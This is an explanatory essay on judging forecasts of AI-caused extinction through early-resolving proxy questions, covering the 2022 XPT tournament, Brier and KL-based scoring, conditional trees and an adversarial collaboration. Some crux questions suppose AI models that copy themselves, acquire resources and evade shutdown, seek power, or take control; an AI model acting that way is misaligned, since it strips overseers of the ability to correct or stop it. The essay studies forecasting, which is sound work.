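# Using early-resolving questions to decide whose AI extinction estimates to trust

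## Why use questions that resolve soon to judge forecasts of extinction?

Informed people disagree widely about the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction by 2100. Many specialists in AI risk put it at several percent or more, while forecasters with strong records on other subjects mostly put it well under one percent. Nobody will know before then which group was closer to the truth, and decisions about regulation and research funding cannot wait that long.

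One proposed remedy is to use early-resolving proxy questions, which have clear answers within a few years and stand in for the ultimate question of whether AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each side writes down probabilities for the proxy questions, and observers adjust how much they trust each side as the answers come in.

### The 2022 tournament

The disagreement is best documented in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran from June through October 2022. In a forecasting tournament, many people put probabilities on the same questions, and the organisers score the forecasts once the answers are known. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 on the first large geopolitical tournament, which was designed to measure how accurate political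 experts were.

The XPT brought together 169 people in two groups. One group was superforecasters, generalists who earned the name through measured accuracy on short-run questions, mostly geopolitical and economic. The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a four-year, 500-question tournament sponsored by the US government (*Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*). According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), only about 1.5 percent of the project's already keen volunteers were superforecasters. Their advantage was large. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites the finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, though both periods are shorter than a year.

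The other participants were domain experts, whom the institute found through advertising and through outreach to academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's companion post on the AI results reverses these totals, but it also lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so Williams's count must be right. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A reader quotes these percentages from the full report in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

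The organisers defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe as at least 10 percent of humans dying within five years. About 30 of the experts counted as AI specialists. Hadshar gives these median estimates for extinction and catastrophe caused by AI.

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
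| extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

For extinction by 2100, the medians differ by a factor of about eight. When the institute later recruited 22 people specifically because they disagreed, the concerned camp's estimate was more than a hundred times the sceptical camp's. The concerned camp gives high probabilities of AI-caused catastrophe, and the sceptical camp gives low ones. These camps overlap with experts and superforecasters but are not the same groups.

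All of these estimates are uncertain. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million. One of the institute's staff thought that tournament participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, but the tournament had not tested this.

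After four months, discussion had done little to close the gap between superforecasters and experts, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an outside study that relies on the XPT's numbers, participants first forecast alone, then debated with others of their own type. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts to debate and forecast again, and offered money for persuasive explanations. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for confirming evidence more freely when they don't expect embarrassing feedback. They also note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Participants gave more practical reasons, including anonymous teammates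 and waits of more than a week for a reply. Half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. If missing feedback is even part of the explanation, it makes sense to try questions that resolve early.

### Why nobody can score the extinction estimates in time

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict. For example, about 70 percent of the things they call 70 percent likely happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing much, by giving every question in a series the long-run average as its probability.

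The Brier score also rewards informative forecasts. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an expert gives an 80 percent chance that some AI system passes a certain test by the end of next year, and a superforecaster gives 30 percent. If a system passes, the expert scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the superforecaster scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If none does, they score 0.64 and 0.09. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25.

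The score is useless in practice for extinction forecasts, because the deadline is 2100 and almost nobody will be left to record the result if extinction happens. The delay alone would be a serious obstacle, although long-range forecasts have been scored before. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation.

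Observers would learn very little by waiting until 2100, because the only outcome anyone could observe is that AI has not caused extinction. In that case, the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38 percent would get a Brier score of about 0.00001, and the experts' forecast of 3 percent would get 0.0009. That difference is roughly 500 times smaller than the one in the AI test example.

The superforecasters gave a 99.62 percent probability that AI would not cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 97 percent. If no such extinction occurs, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or 1.027. An observer who had trusted the two groups equally would then lean towards the superforecasters by 50.7 to 49.3. To reach odds of ten to one, the observer would need to see about 86 independent worlds reach 2100 without extinction from AI. The absence of an AI catastrophe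 by 2100 would be slightly stronger evidence, because the catastrophe estimates are larger, and would shift the balance to 52.7 against 47.3.

A different scoring formula would not help much. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring for such rare events. Logarithmic scoring is more sensitive to differences between probabilities near zero, and it gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who calls something impossible that then happens. But the score would still depend on a single non-event, which gives little information about whose forecast was better.

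The XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring as a stopgap for questions with deadlines after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the organisers rewarded those who predicted best. This method gives results within days. Superforecasters did better at this than experts, and within both groups the better scorers gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar is cautious about this result because the superforecasters' lead came from predicting other superforecasters, who form a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Reciprocal scoring also cannot expose an error that everyone shares, because that requires checking forecasts against events.

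### The method in four steps

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that are plainly relevant to extinction take decades to resolve, while the relevance of questions that resolve quickly and cleanly is debatable. Using early-resolving questions means accepting some loss of relevance to get an answer sooner.

1. **Find questions on which the camps differ.** If both camps put an event at 60 percent, its outcome cannot separate them. Such questions are harder to find than the size of the disagreement suggests. In the XPT, the people most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, and a later joint search for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate on the ultimate question, explained little of the gap.

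2. **Record the forecasts.** Each side gives a probability, with the wording and the deadline fixed in advance, so that nobody can reinterpret a prediction afterwards. XPT participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

3. **Wait for the answers.** By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The next wave is due in 2030.

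4. **Revise trust.** Return to the expert who gave 80 percent to the AI test and the superforecaster who gave 30. If a system passes, the result favours the expert by 80 to 30, and an observer who began at 50-50 moves to about 73 percent trust in the expert.

The last figure depends on the strong assumption that whoever is right about AI tests is right about extinction to the same degree. Transfer is the degree to which accuracy on one kind of question predicts accuracy on another, and nobody has measured it between AI benchmarks and extinction. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, or to distant dates. The same doubt applies to experts, who mostly lack a comparable record even on short-range questions. A forecaster can also be right for the wrong reasons, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out, so one success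 is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

### Event evidence and track-record evidence

The answer to an early-resolving question can change an observer's estimate of extinction risk in two ways. The outcome may itself bear on whether AI will cause extinction, whoever predicted it (event evidence), or it may bear on which forecaster deserves more trust (track-record evidence). The two are easy to confuse because a question about AI often provides both.

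The XPT question about the cost of green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, provides only track-record evidence. In 2024 the cost was $7.50 per kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Those errors are some evidence of how well each group judges the pace of a technology, but the price of hydrogen has no bearing on whether AI will kill people.

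A war between major powers could be event evidence alone. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned camp in the later project would change its estimates of AI risk considerably if two such powers declared war by 2030 and fought for at least a year. One likely reason is that governments at war would spend heavily on AI. If both camps had given the war the same probability, its outbreak would change the estimated risk but not the camps' relative standing as forecasters. The war would also be track-record evidence if they had given different probabilities, so the classification depends on the recorded forecasts as well as on the subject of the question.

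Some questions clearly provide evidence about both the risk and the forecasters. In the same project, participants considered whether METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance and said that, if it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, so by their own account it would be event evidence. It would also favour a forecaster who had said 20 percent over the sceptics by a factor of twenty.

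Some questions are little help in judging forecasts of extinction, such as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's example of whether the Boston Red Sox will win baseball's World Series. The result has no connection with AI, and it can't distinguish between forecasters if they all start from roughly the same bookmakers' odds. Hundreds of baseball forecasts might show who is calibrated about baseball, but that would be weak evidence of who is calibrated about extinction.

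Separating the event evidence from the track record matters most when they would move an estimate in opposite directions. Suppose an observer trusts the XPT's two groups equally and averages their estimates of extinction by 2100, 3 percent from the experts and 0.38 percent from the superforecasters, to get 1.69 percent. Suppose also that the experts had given a 60 percent chance to a working international treaty on dangerous AI by 2030, the superforecasters had given it 30 percent, and governments then sign one, leading both groups to cut their extinction estimates by a third. On the event evidence alone, the average falls to 1.13 percent. On the track record alone, again assuming that skill on the early question transfers fully to the extinction question, trust in the experts rises to two-thirds and the average rises to 2.13 percent. With both changes, it falls to 1.42 percent. The observer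 ends up less worried despite placing more trust in the more worried group, and using only the track record would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

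## How can a question's usefulness be measured before it is answered?

Public forecasting platforms carry hundreds of questions about AI, but the answers to many of them would barely change anyone's estimate of extinction risk. Relying on early-resolving questions therefore requires a way to pick out the useful ones beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute uses two measures. Value of information (VOI) is how much a forecaster expects the answer to a question to change their own estimate of extinction risk. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer should change the disagreement between two forecasters, averaged over the possible answers. Both depend on conditional forecasts, which are probabilities people give assuming that some other event happens.

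### Value of information

VOI is calculated from three of a forecaster's probabilities. P(U) is the probability of the ultimate outcome, here extinction from AI by 2100. P(c) is the probability of a possible crux, and P(U|c) is the probability the forecaster would give to extinction if they learned that the crux had happened. For example, a forecaster might put P(U) at 10 percent, P(c) at 20 percent and P(U|c) at 30 percent.

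These numbers also fix the forecaster's estimate if the crux does not happen, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

0.10 = 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × P(U|not c)

The solution is P(U|not c) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05, so the forecaster will end up at either 30 percent or 5 percent.

The next step is to measure the size of each change. Simple subtraction would treat a rise from 0.1 to 1.1 percent like a rise from 50 to 51 percent, although the first multiplies the estimated risk by eleven. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence of a new estimate q from an old estimate p is

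KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. On this measure, the rise from 0.1 to 1.1 percent is about 80 times as large as the rise from 50 to 51 percent. The divergence is also the forecaster's average improvement in logarithmic score from replacing p with q, if q is correct.

In the example, the move from 10 to 30 percent comes to 0.222 bits and the move from 10 to 5 percent comes to 0.024 bits. VOI is the average of the two, again weighted by their probabilities:

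VOI = 0.20 × 0.222 + 0.80 × 0.024 = 0.064 bits

That figure means little by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the largest value it could have. The most informative answer imaginable would tell the forecaster outright whether extinction happens. The expected gain from learning that is the entropy of P(U), a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50 percent and zero at 0 and 100:

H(U) = −0.10 × log 0.10 − 0.90 × log 0.90 = 0.469 bits

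Dividing 0.064 by 0.469 gives about 14 percent. This "percentage of maximum" is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that they expect the answer to remove. It doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm, which is useful because published calculations handle the base inconsistently. The code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, for example, uses base 10 but labels its results as bits.

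The reduction in uncertainty holds only on average. If the crux happens, the forecaster moves from 10 percent to 30 percent, which is closer to an even chance, and entropy rises from 0.469 to 0.881 bits. If the crux does not happen, entropy falls to 0.286. The weighted average of the two is 0.405, which is 0.064 below the starting point and so agrees with the VOI. (A technical note by McCaslin and colleagues equates the divergence after a positive answer with a fall in entropy, which is true only of the average over both answers.)

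Expressing VOI as a percentage of its maximum makes it possible to compare sceptics with worried experts. Someone who already puts extinction at 0.1 percent has little uncertainty to remove, so any question will have a low VOI in bits. One superforecaster in the 2024 study put extinction at 0.1 percent and a certain kind of AI incident at 0.5 percent, but would have raised the extinction estimate to 10 percent if the incident happened. Cases in which the incident happens therefore made up half of this person's estimated extinction risk. The question's VOI is only 0.003 bits, about a twentieth of the figure in the example above, but that is 25 percent of the maximum for this forecaster.

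The measure is also awkward in that a question can score high even when it will almost certainly resolve without changing the estimate much. In this case, the respondent gave a 99.5 percent chance that the incident would not happen, which would only lower the estimate from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. More than nine-tenths of the VOI came from the 0.5 percent chance that it would happen.

### Value of discrimination

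VOI concerns one person's beliefs. To compare two people, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, add up what each would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. For two estimates a and b, this sum simplifies to

D = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

where the odds of a are a/(1 − a). VOD is the present disagreement minus the expected disagreement once the answer is in:

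VOD = D now − [P(c) × D if c + P(not c) × D if not c]

The two forecasters may disagree about P(c), so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means they should expect the answer to bring their extinction estimates closer together, and a negative one means they should expect the gap to widen.

A question can have a high VOI for both camps without bringing them closer together. For example, two forecasters might both give the crux a 20 percent chance, and both might triple their extinction estimates if it happened and halve them if it did not.

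| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 10% | 1% |
| P(c) | 20% | 20% |
| P(U\|c) | 30% | 3% |
| P(U\|not c) | 5% | 0.5% |
| VOI, as percentage of maximum | 14% | 7% |

The gap between them is now 9 percentage points. It will grow to 27 points if the crux happens and shrink to 4.5 if it does not. With a 20% chance that the crux happens, the expected gap is still 9 points. Measured in bits, the expected disagreement rises from 0.311 to 0.327, so VOD is slightly below zero. Both people would learn a good deal about extinction risk, but neither would expect their estimates to move closer together.

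More generally, if two people with consistent beliefs give a crux the same probability, VOD can never be positive, because KL divergence is convex. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. The same condition applies to track-record evidence.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a positive VOD with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Alice puts the chance of AGI at 99 percent and Bob puts it at 1 percent. Bob thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 60 percent if AGI arrives and 0.4 percent if it doesn't, which makes 1 percent overall. Alice thinks it is 60 percent either way. If AGI arrives, they will agree completely, and if it doesn't, their disagreement will grow by about a fifth. The compromise probability of AGI is 50 percent, so they should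 expect their disagreement to shrink by about 40 percent. Alice's VOI is zero, because neither answer would change her estimate. The 50 percent is a strange figure to rely on, since neither Alice nor Bob believes anything close to it.

VOI also depends on whose P(c) is used. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' scores using the concerned camp's probabilities for the events but keeping the sceptics' stated updates. For the question of whether METR or a similar body would find that AI models can copy themselves and evade shutdown, the median score rose about 120-fold, and the question moved from eighth place to second. Its original score was low mainly because the sceptics did not expect such a finding. Given the concerned camp's probabilities, the finding was one of the likeliest ways for the sceptics to change their minds.

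Both measures leave out track-record evidence. The XPT's question about green hydrogen would score zero on both, however far apart the predictions were. An organiser who wants to know whom to trust has to separately compare the camps' probabilities for the proxy question.

### The conditional trees study

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues set out to produce high-VOI questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They found the experts through the project's funder and their own contacts, and this group was unusually worried about AI. Thirteen of the 21 put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10 percent and only one put it below 1 percent, while the median AI expert in the XPT gave 3 percent. The researchers included the superforecasters partly to represent people with lower estimates.

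Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would raise it, usually at three successive dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The interviewers wanted events with at least a 10 percent chance, if necessary assuming that the previous event on the path had happened. For each event, the interviewee said how their estimate of extinction would change. The result is a conditional tree, a simplified diagram in which each branch has a probability and the last branches lead to the ultimate question. Most people understood the idea in about ten minutes, and many experts said it made them think in new ways. The institute promised $1,000 to interviewees who supplied one of the most valuable questions.

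Staff then turned the interview notes into 75 resolvable questions. One expert had mentioned an AI accident that killed more than 100 people or cost more than $1 billion. The final wording added a deadline of 2050, a one-year window for the damage and a rule excluding incidents that investigators could attribute entirely to human error or malice. Staff also adjusted thresholds so that neither answer would be nearly certain, since a question with a predictable answer has little VOI.

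Rating all 75 questions at 20 minutes each would have taken each participant 25 hours, so the team first had eight superforecasters filter the questions, spending about a minute on each. The concerned experts were busy, so five of the institute's staff and collaborators, who knew those experts' views well, ranked the questions on their behalf.

The main round included eleven interview questions and two popular questions from forecasting platforms, and the team later added two more interview questions. Most of the eleven had scored well on VOI or VOD in the filter, but the team drew two of them at random from the questions that both groups had placed in the bottom half, to check whether the filter worked.

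The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25 percent. Eleven concerned experts, whose average estimate was 16.8 percent, each rated three or six randomly chosen questions, so each question received only four to six expert ratings. All the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the study cannot separate the effect of opinions about AI from the effect of professional background.

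### The ninefold advantage over popular questions

For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues had the superforecasters rate ten AI questions that were popular on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten of these. Among questions resolving by about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

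Superforecasters saw essentially no connection between some of the popular questions and extinction. The questions on whether AI would generate a high-quality film on request and whether a language model would beat a top chess grandmaster both scored 0.00 percent. The highest score among the ten was 0.28 percent, for the question on whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the alignment of superintelligent AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals people intend.

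The ninefold figure overstates what the interviews achieved. Most of the interview questions in the comparison had been chosen as the best of 75, partly by the people who supplied the final ratings. The platform questions were included for their popularity, and nobody had selected them for VOI. A fairer test would apply the same filter to a few hundred platform questions and compare the best 13 with the interview questions.

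The comparison also reflects only the superforecasters' opinions. The experts rated just two of the platform questions. One, on whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040, scored 4.19 percent, higher than all but two of the interview questions the experts saw. For people already worried about AI, a popular question about capabilities may be more useful than most questions from expensive interviews.

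The process is expensive because it requires more than 20 interviews, a writing team and two rounds of ratings. McCaslin and colleagues suggest making it cheaper with shorter interviews, crowdsourcing or language models. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a small contest in 2023 in which participants judged crux questions without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative than those from people in the room. The contest was too small to settle much, but current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5.

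### What each group found informative

The table gives the average percentage of maximum for selected questions. The last two are from the platforms.

| Event | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | no ratings |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or other basic services | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
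| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible soon and cheaply | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and AI safety gets too little political attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI exists that passes tests of alignment | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
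| AI passes a strict version of the Turing test | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Machines match human intelligence | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Superforecasters favoured questions about concrete harm. Experts valued some of those too, but they got much more from questions about whether alignment had succeeded. The groups differed most on the absence of an aligned AGI by 2070, which came first for the experts and seventh for the superforecasters among the 13 questions that both groups rated. If there were no aligned AGI by then, experts would on average have multiplied their estimate of extinction by 1.5, while superforecasters would have cut theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all, which would mean that the two groups interpreted the question differently.

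For anyone who hopes to settle the dispute soon, the dates in the table matter more than the topics. The concerned experts, whose high estimates are in dispute, had an average score of 0.63 percent for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9 percent for the later ones, a statistically significant difference (p = .043). They expected to learn roughly nine times as much from questions whose answers may not arrive until the 2040s or later. Superforecasters saw little difference, with averages of 1.2 and 1.5 percent for the interview questions.

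Even the best question left almost all of the superforecasters' uncertainty in place, but a score of about 6 percent is not trivial. Someone who gives extinction a 0.25 percent chance and the crux a 6 percent chance would get about that score by planning to raise their extinction estimate to 1.6 percent if the crux happened. If it did not happen, which is much more likely, their estimate would fall only to about 0.16 percent.

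Several answers together could change a forecast more than one answer could. Seven of the superforecasters considered all sixteen combinations of answers to four of the top questions. On average, their extinction estimates would rise to about eleven times their starting value if all four events happened, and fall to about 0.3 times that value if none did. However, two of the four questions do not resolve until 2050.

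### How reliable are the scores?

With so few raters, one person can decide a question's rank. The rating that reached 25 percent of the maximum was for the second question in the table, on AI systems that cut people off from basic services. That question's eight ratings averaged 3.55 percent, for a total of about 28, so the other seven superforecasters averaged only about 0.5 percent. Leaving out the 25 percent rating reduces the ninefold advantage over platform questions to roughly sixfold. The top question, on a million deaths, also ranks first because of one person's strong opinion.

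McCaslin and colleagues defend using plain averages because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is possible, but the study gives no way to tell a faction from a mistake or a passing mood. When they simulated other possible samples by redrawing from the same raters, the power-seeking question beat the others for its period 87 percent of the time, and the question about a million deaths did so 67 percent of the time. After correction for the number of comparisons, no difference between individual questions within either group was statistically significant. The contrast between interview and platform questions is better supported than any particular ranking.

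Respondents were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. For the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' one-minute VOI ratings had almost no correlation (0.03) with their 20-minute ratings two months later. Every superforecaster gave the question about deep learning revenue a score of zero in the first round, but in the next round it ranked second among the 2030 questions. The respondent who gave the 25 percent rating had given the same question 1.8 percent the first time. Changes in wording explain some of the differences, as with the question about pathogens, but the question rated 25 percent was worded the same both times.

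For questions resolving later, the correlation was 0.99. This probably reflects a few very high ratings that recurred in both rounds, since the correlations for low-scoring questions were only 0.1 to 0.4.

The staff who stood in for the experts did no better on the early questions. Their rankings for 2030 were strongly negatively correlated with the experts' scores. One of the two questions drawn at random from the bottom half, on AI systems that make purchases by themselves, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. So some of the 62 questions that never reached the main round may well have been better than some that did.

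### Weaknesses of conditional forecasts

All of these scores depend on people being able to say what they would believe in circumstances that haven't arisen. Many of the superforecasters at first gave inconsistent answers. In the example at the start of this section, the forecaster gives extinction a 10 percent chance and the crux a 20 percent chance, so P(U|c) cannot exceed 50 percent. An answer of 60 percent would imply that the probability of extinction without the crux is minus 2.5 percent. The survey software checked for this error, a form of the conjunction fallacy, and prompted people to revise their answers.

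*The promise of conditional forecasting* treats such inconsistencies as information, on the view that people who contradict their earlier estimate after thinking about a crux have learned something. Suppose someone first puts the probability of extinction at 10 percent. They then give the crux a 20 percent chance of occurring, and put extinction at 45 percent if it occurs and 5 percent if it doesn't. These answers imply an overall estimate of 13 percent. It is unclear whether 13 or 10 percent better reflects what the person believes, and the choice affects the VOI.

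Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasting. By the early 2030s observers will be able to score P(c) for the first batch of questions, but not P(U|c), which has the same deadline as the ultimate question. A forecaster with a badly mistaken theory of AI risk could assign a high VOI to a question that has nothing to do with the real danger, and no early answer would reveal the mistake. The institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where the ultimate question resolves quickly, but success there would be weak evidence of accuracy on questions that span decades.

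A conditional forecast can also reflect correlation without causation. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) imagines someone in 2025 asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer could be yes simply because a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then persists. That answer is good enough for someone who only wants to predict the economy, but it doesn't tell a voter whether electing Democrats would do harm. Similarly, an AI incident can be evidence of danger without adding to it, so a high VOI doesn't show that preventing the incident would make extinction less likely.

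An alarming incident short of catastrophe, or "warning shot", would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also reduce the danger by frightening governments and companies into acting. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2024 study, Will Aldred questioned why the experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely after a warning shot as without one. He added that the most dangerous systems might be good at avoiding such incidents.

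P(U|c) combines these effects in a single number, which can hide how important an event is. Suppose the incident in the first example would still raise the estimate from 10 to 30 percent if nobody reacted, but the forecaster expects a reaction strong enough to halve the risk. P(U|c) is then 15 percent, and the question's score falls from 14 percent of the maximum to about 1 percent, even though the forecaster still considers the incident highly revealing and the reaction highly effective. Splitting the question in two, with one about the incident and another about the response, would recover most of the hidden information.

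AI forecasters could make this kind of splitting practical. Combining ten yes-or-no background conditions produces 1,024 cases, far too many to ask a person about. Alexander reports that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts he spoke to thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters on those. The institute is working on a better measurement. It is also testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

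Even a sound conditional forecast may not predict how the forecaster will later update. McCaslin and colleagues propose surveying their participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether people change their estimates as they said they would. Until then, the closest thing to a test is the survey of sixteen combinations in early 2024, about seven months after the main round. Two of the seven superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. The four questions were still open, so their answers could not have caused the change. McCaslin and colleagues attribute it to events in the intervening months or to the exercise of thinking through the scenarios. By comparison, the superforecasters had said that the finding about cheap extinction-level pathogens, one of their most informative questions,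 would on average less than double their estimates.

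## What happened when the two camps looked for such questions together?

The conditional trees study collected each person's ratings separately. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had the two camps look for cruxes together in an adversarial collaboration. In this format, opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly, then try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2024, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

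The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This is slightly broader than extinction because it also includes a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

### The participants and their work

The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the XPT, where they had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent and given good written reasons. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The institute wanted people who would probably put the risk above 10 percent and could explain why. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, recommended some of them, and the institute found others at research groups such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch.

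Those thresholds did not separate the camps cleanly. Three of the concerned participants started at 10 percent or lower, and two sceptics started above 1 percent. By the end, the lowest estimate in the concerned camp was 2.4 percent and the highest among the sceptics was 2 percent.

The project lasted eight weeks. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, which rewards time spent more than accuracy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Part of the difference came from extra preparation by the sceptics, who read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century's AI could matter so much. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

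Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarised each other's views and then proposed possible cruxes. The calls, an online forum and the institute's staff produced about 250 ideas. Staff turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four that participants studied for about an hour.

### Estimates before and after

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. But the sceptics' average fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, away from the other camp.

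Some of this movement came from the news. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited that response, including one who went from 60 to 30 percent. Another credited the discussions with drawing attention to scenarios in which AI takes control without killing everyone. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how far the same people would have moved without eight weeks of argument.

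These changes also conflict with what the concerned participants had said would change their minds. They mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference. The median concerned participant put the risk at 21 percent whether or not the US government required testing of AI systems before release. Yet three concerned participants lowered their estimates when policymakers and the public merely began to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues list this inconsistency among the study's limitations. It is some of the most direct evidence that conditional forecasts can poorly predict how people later update their estimates.

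### The strongest cruxes

The table lists questions that ranked high for one of the camps or for narrowing the gap between them. All resolve by about 2030. The "risk" columns give the median estimated probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it does not.

| Event | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
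|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
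| The XPT superforecasters' median risk estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
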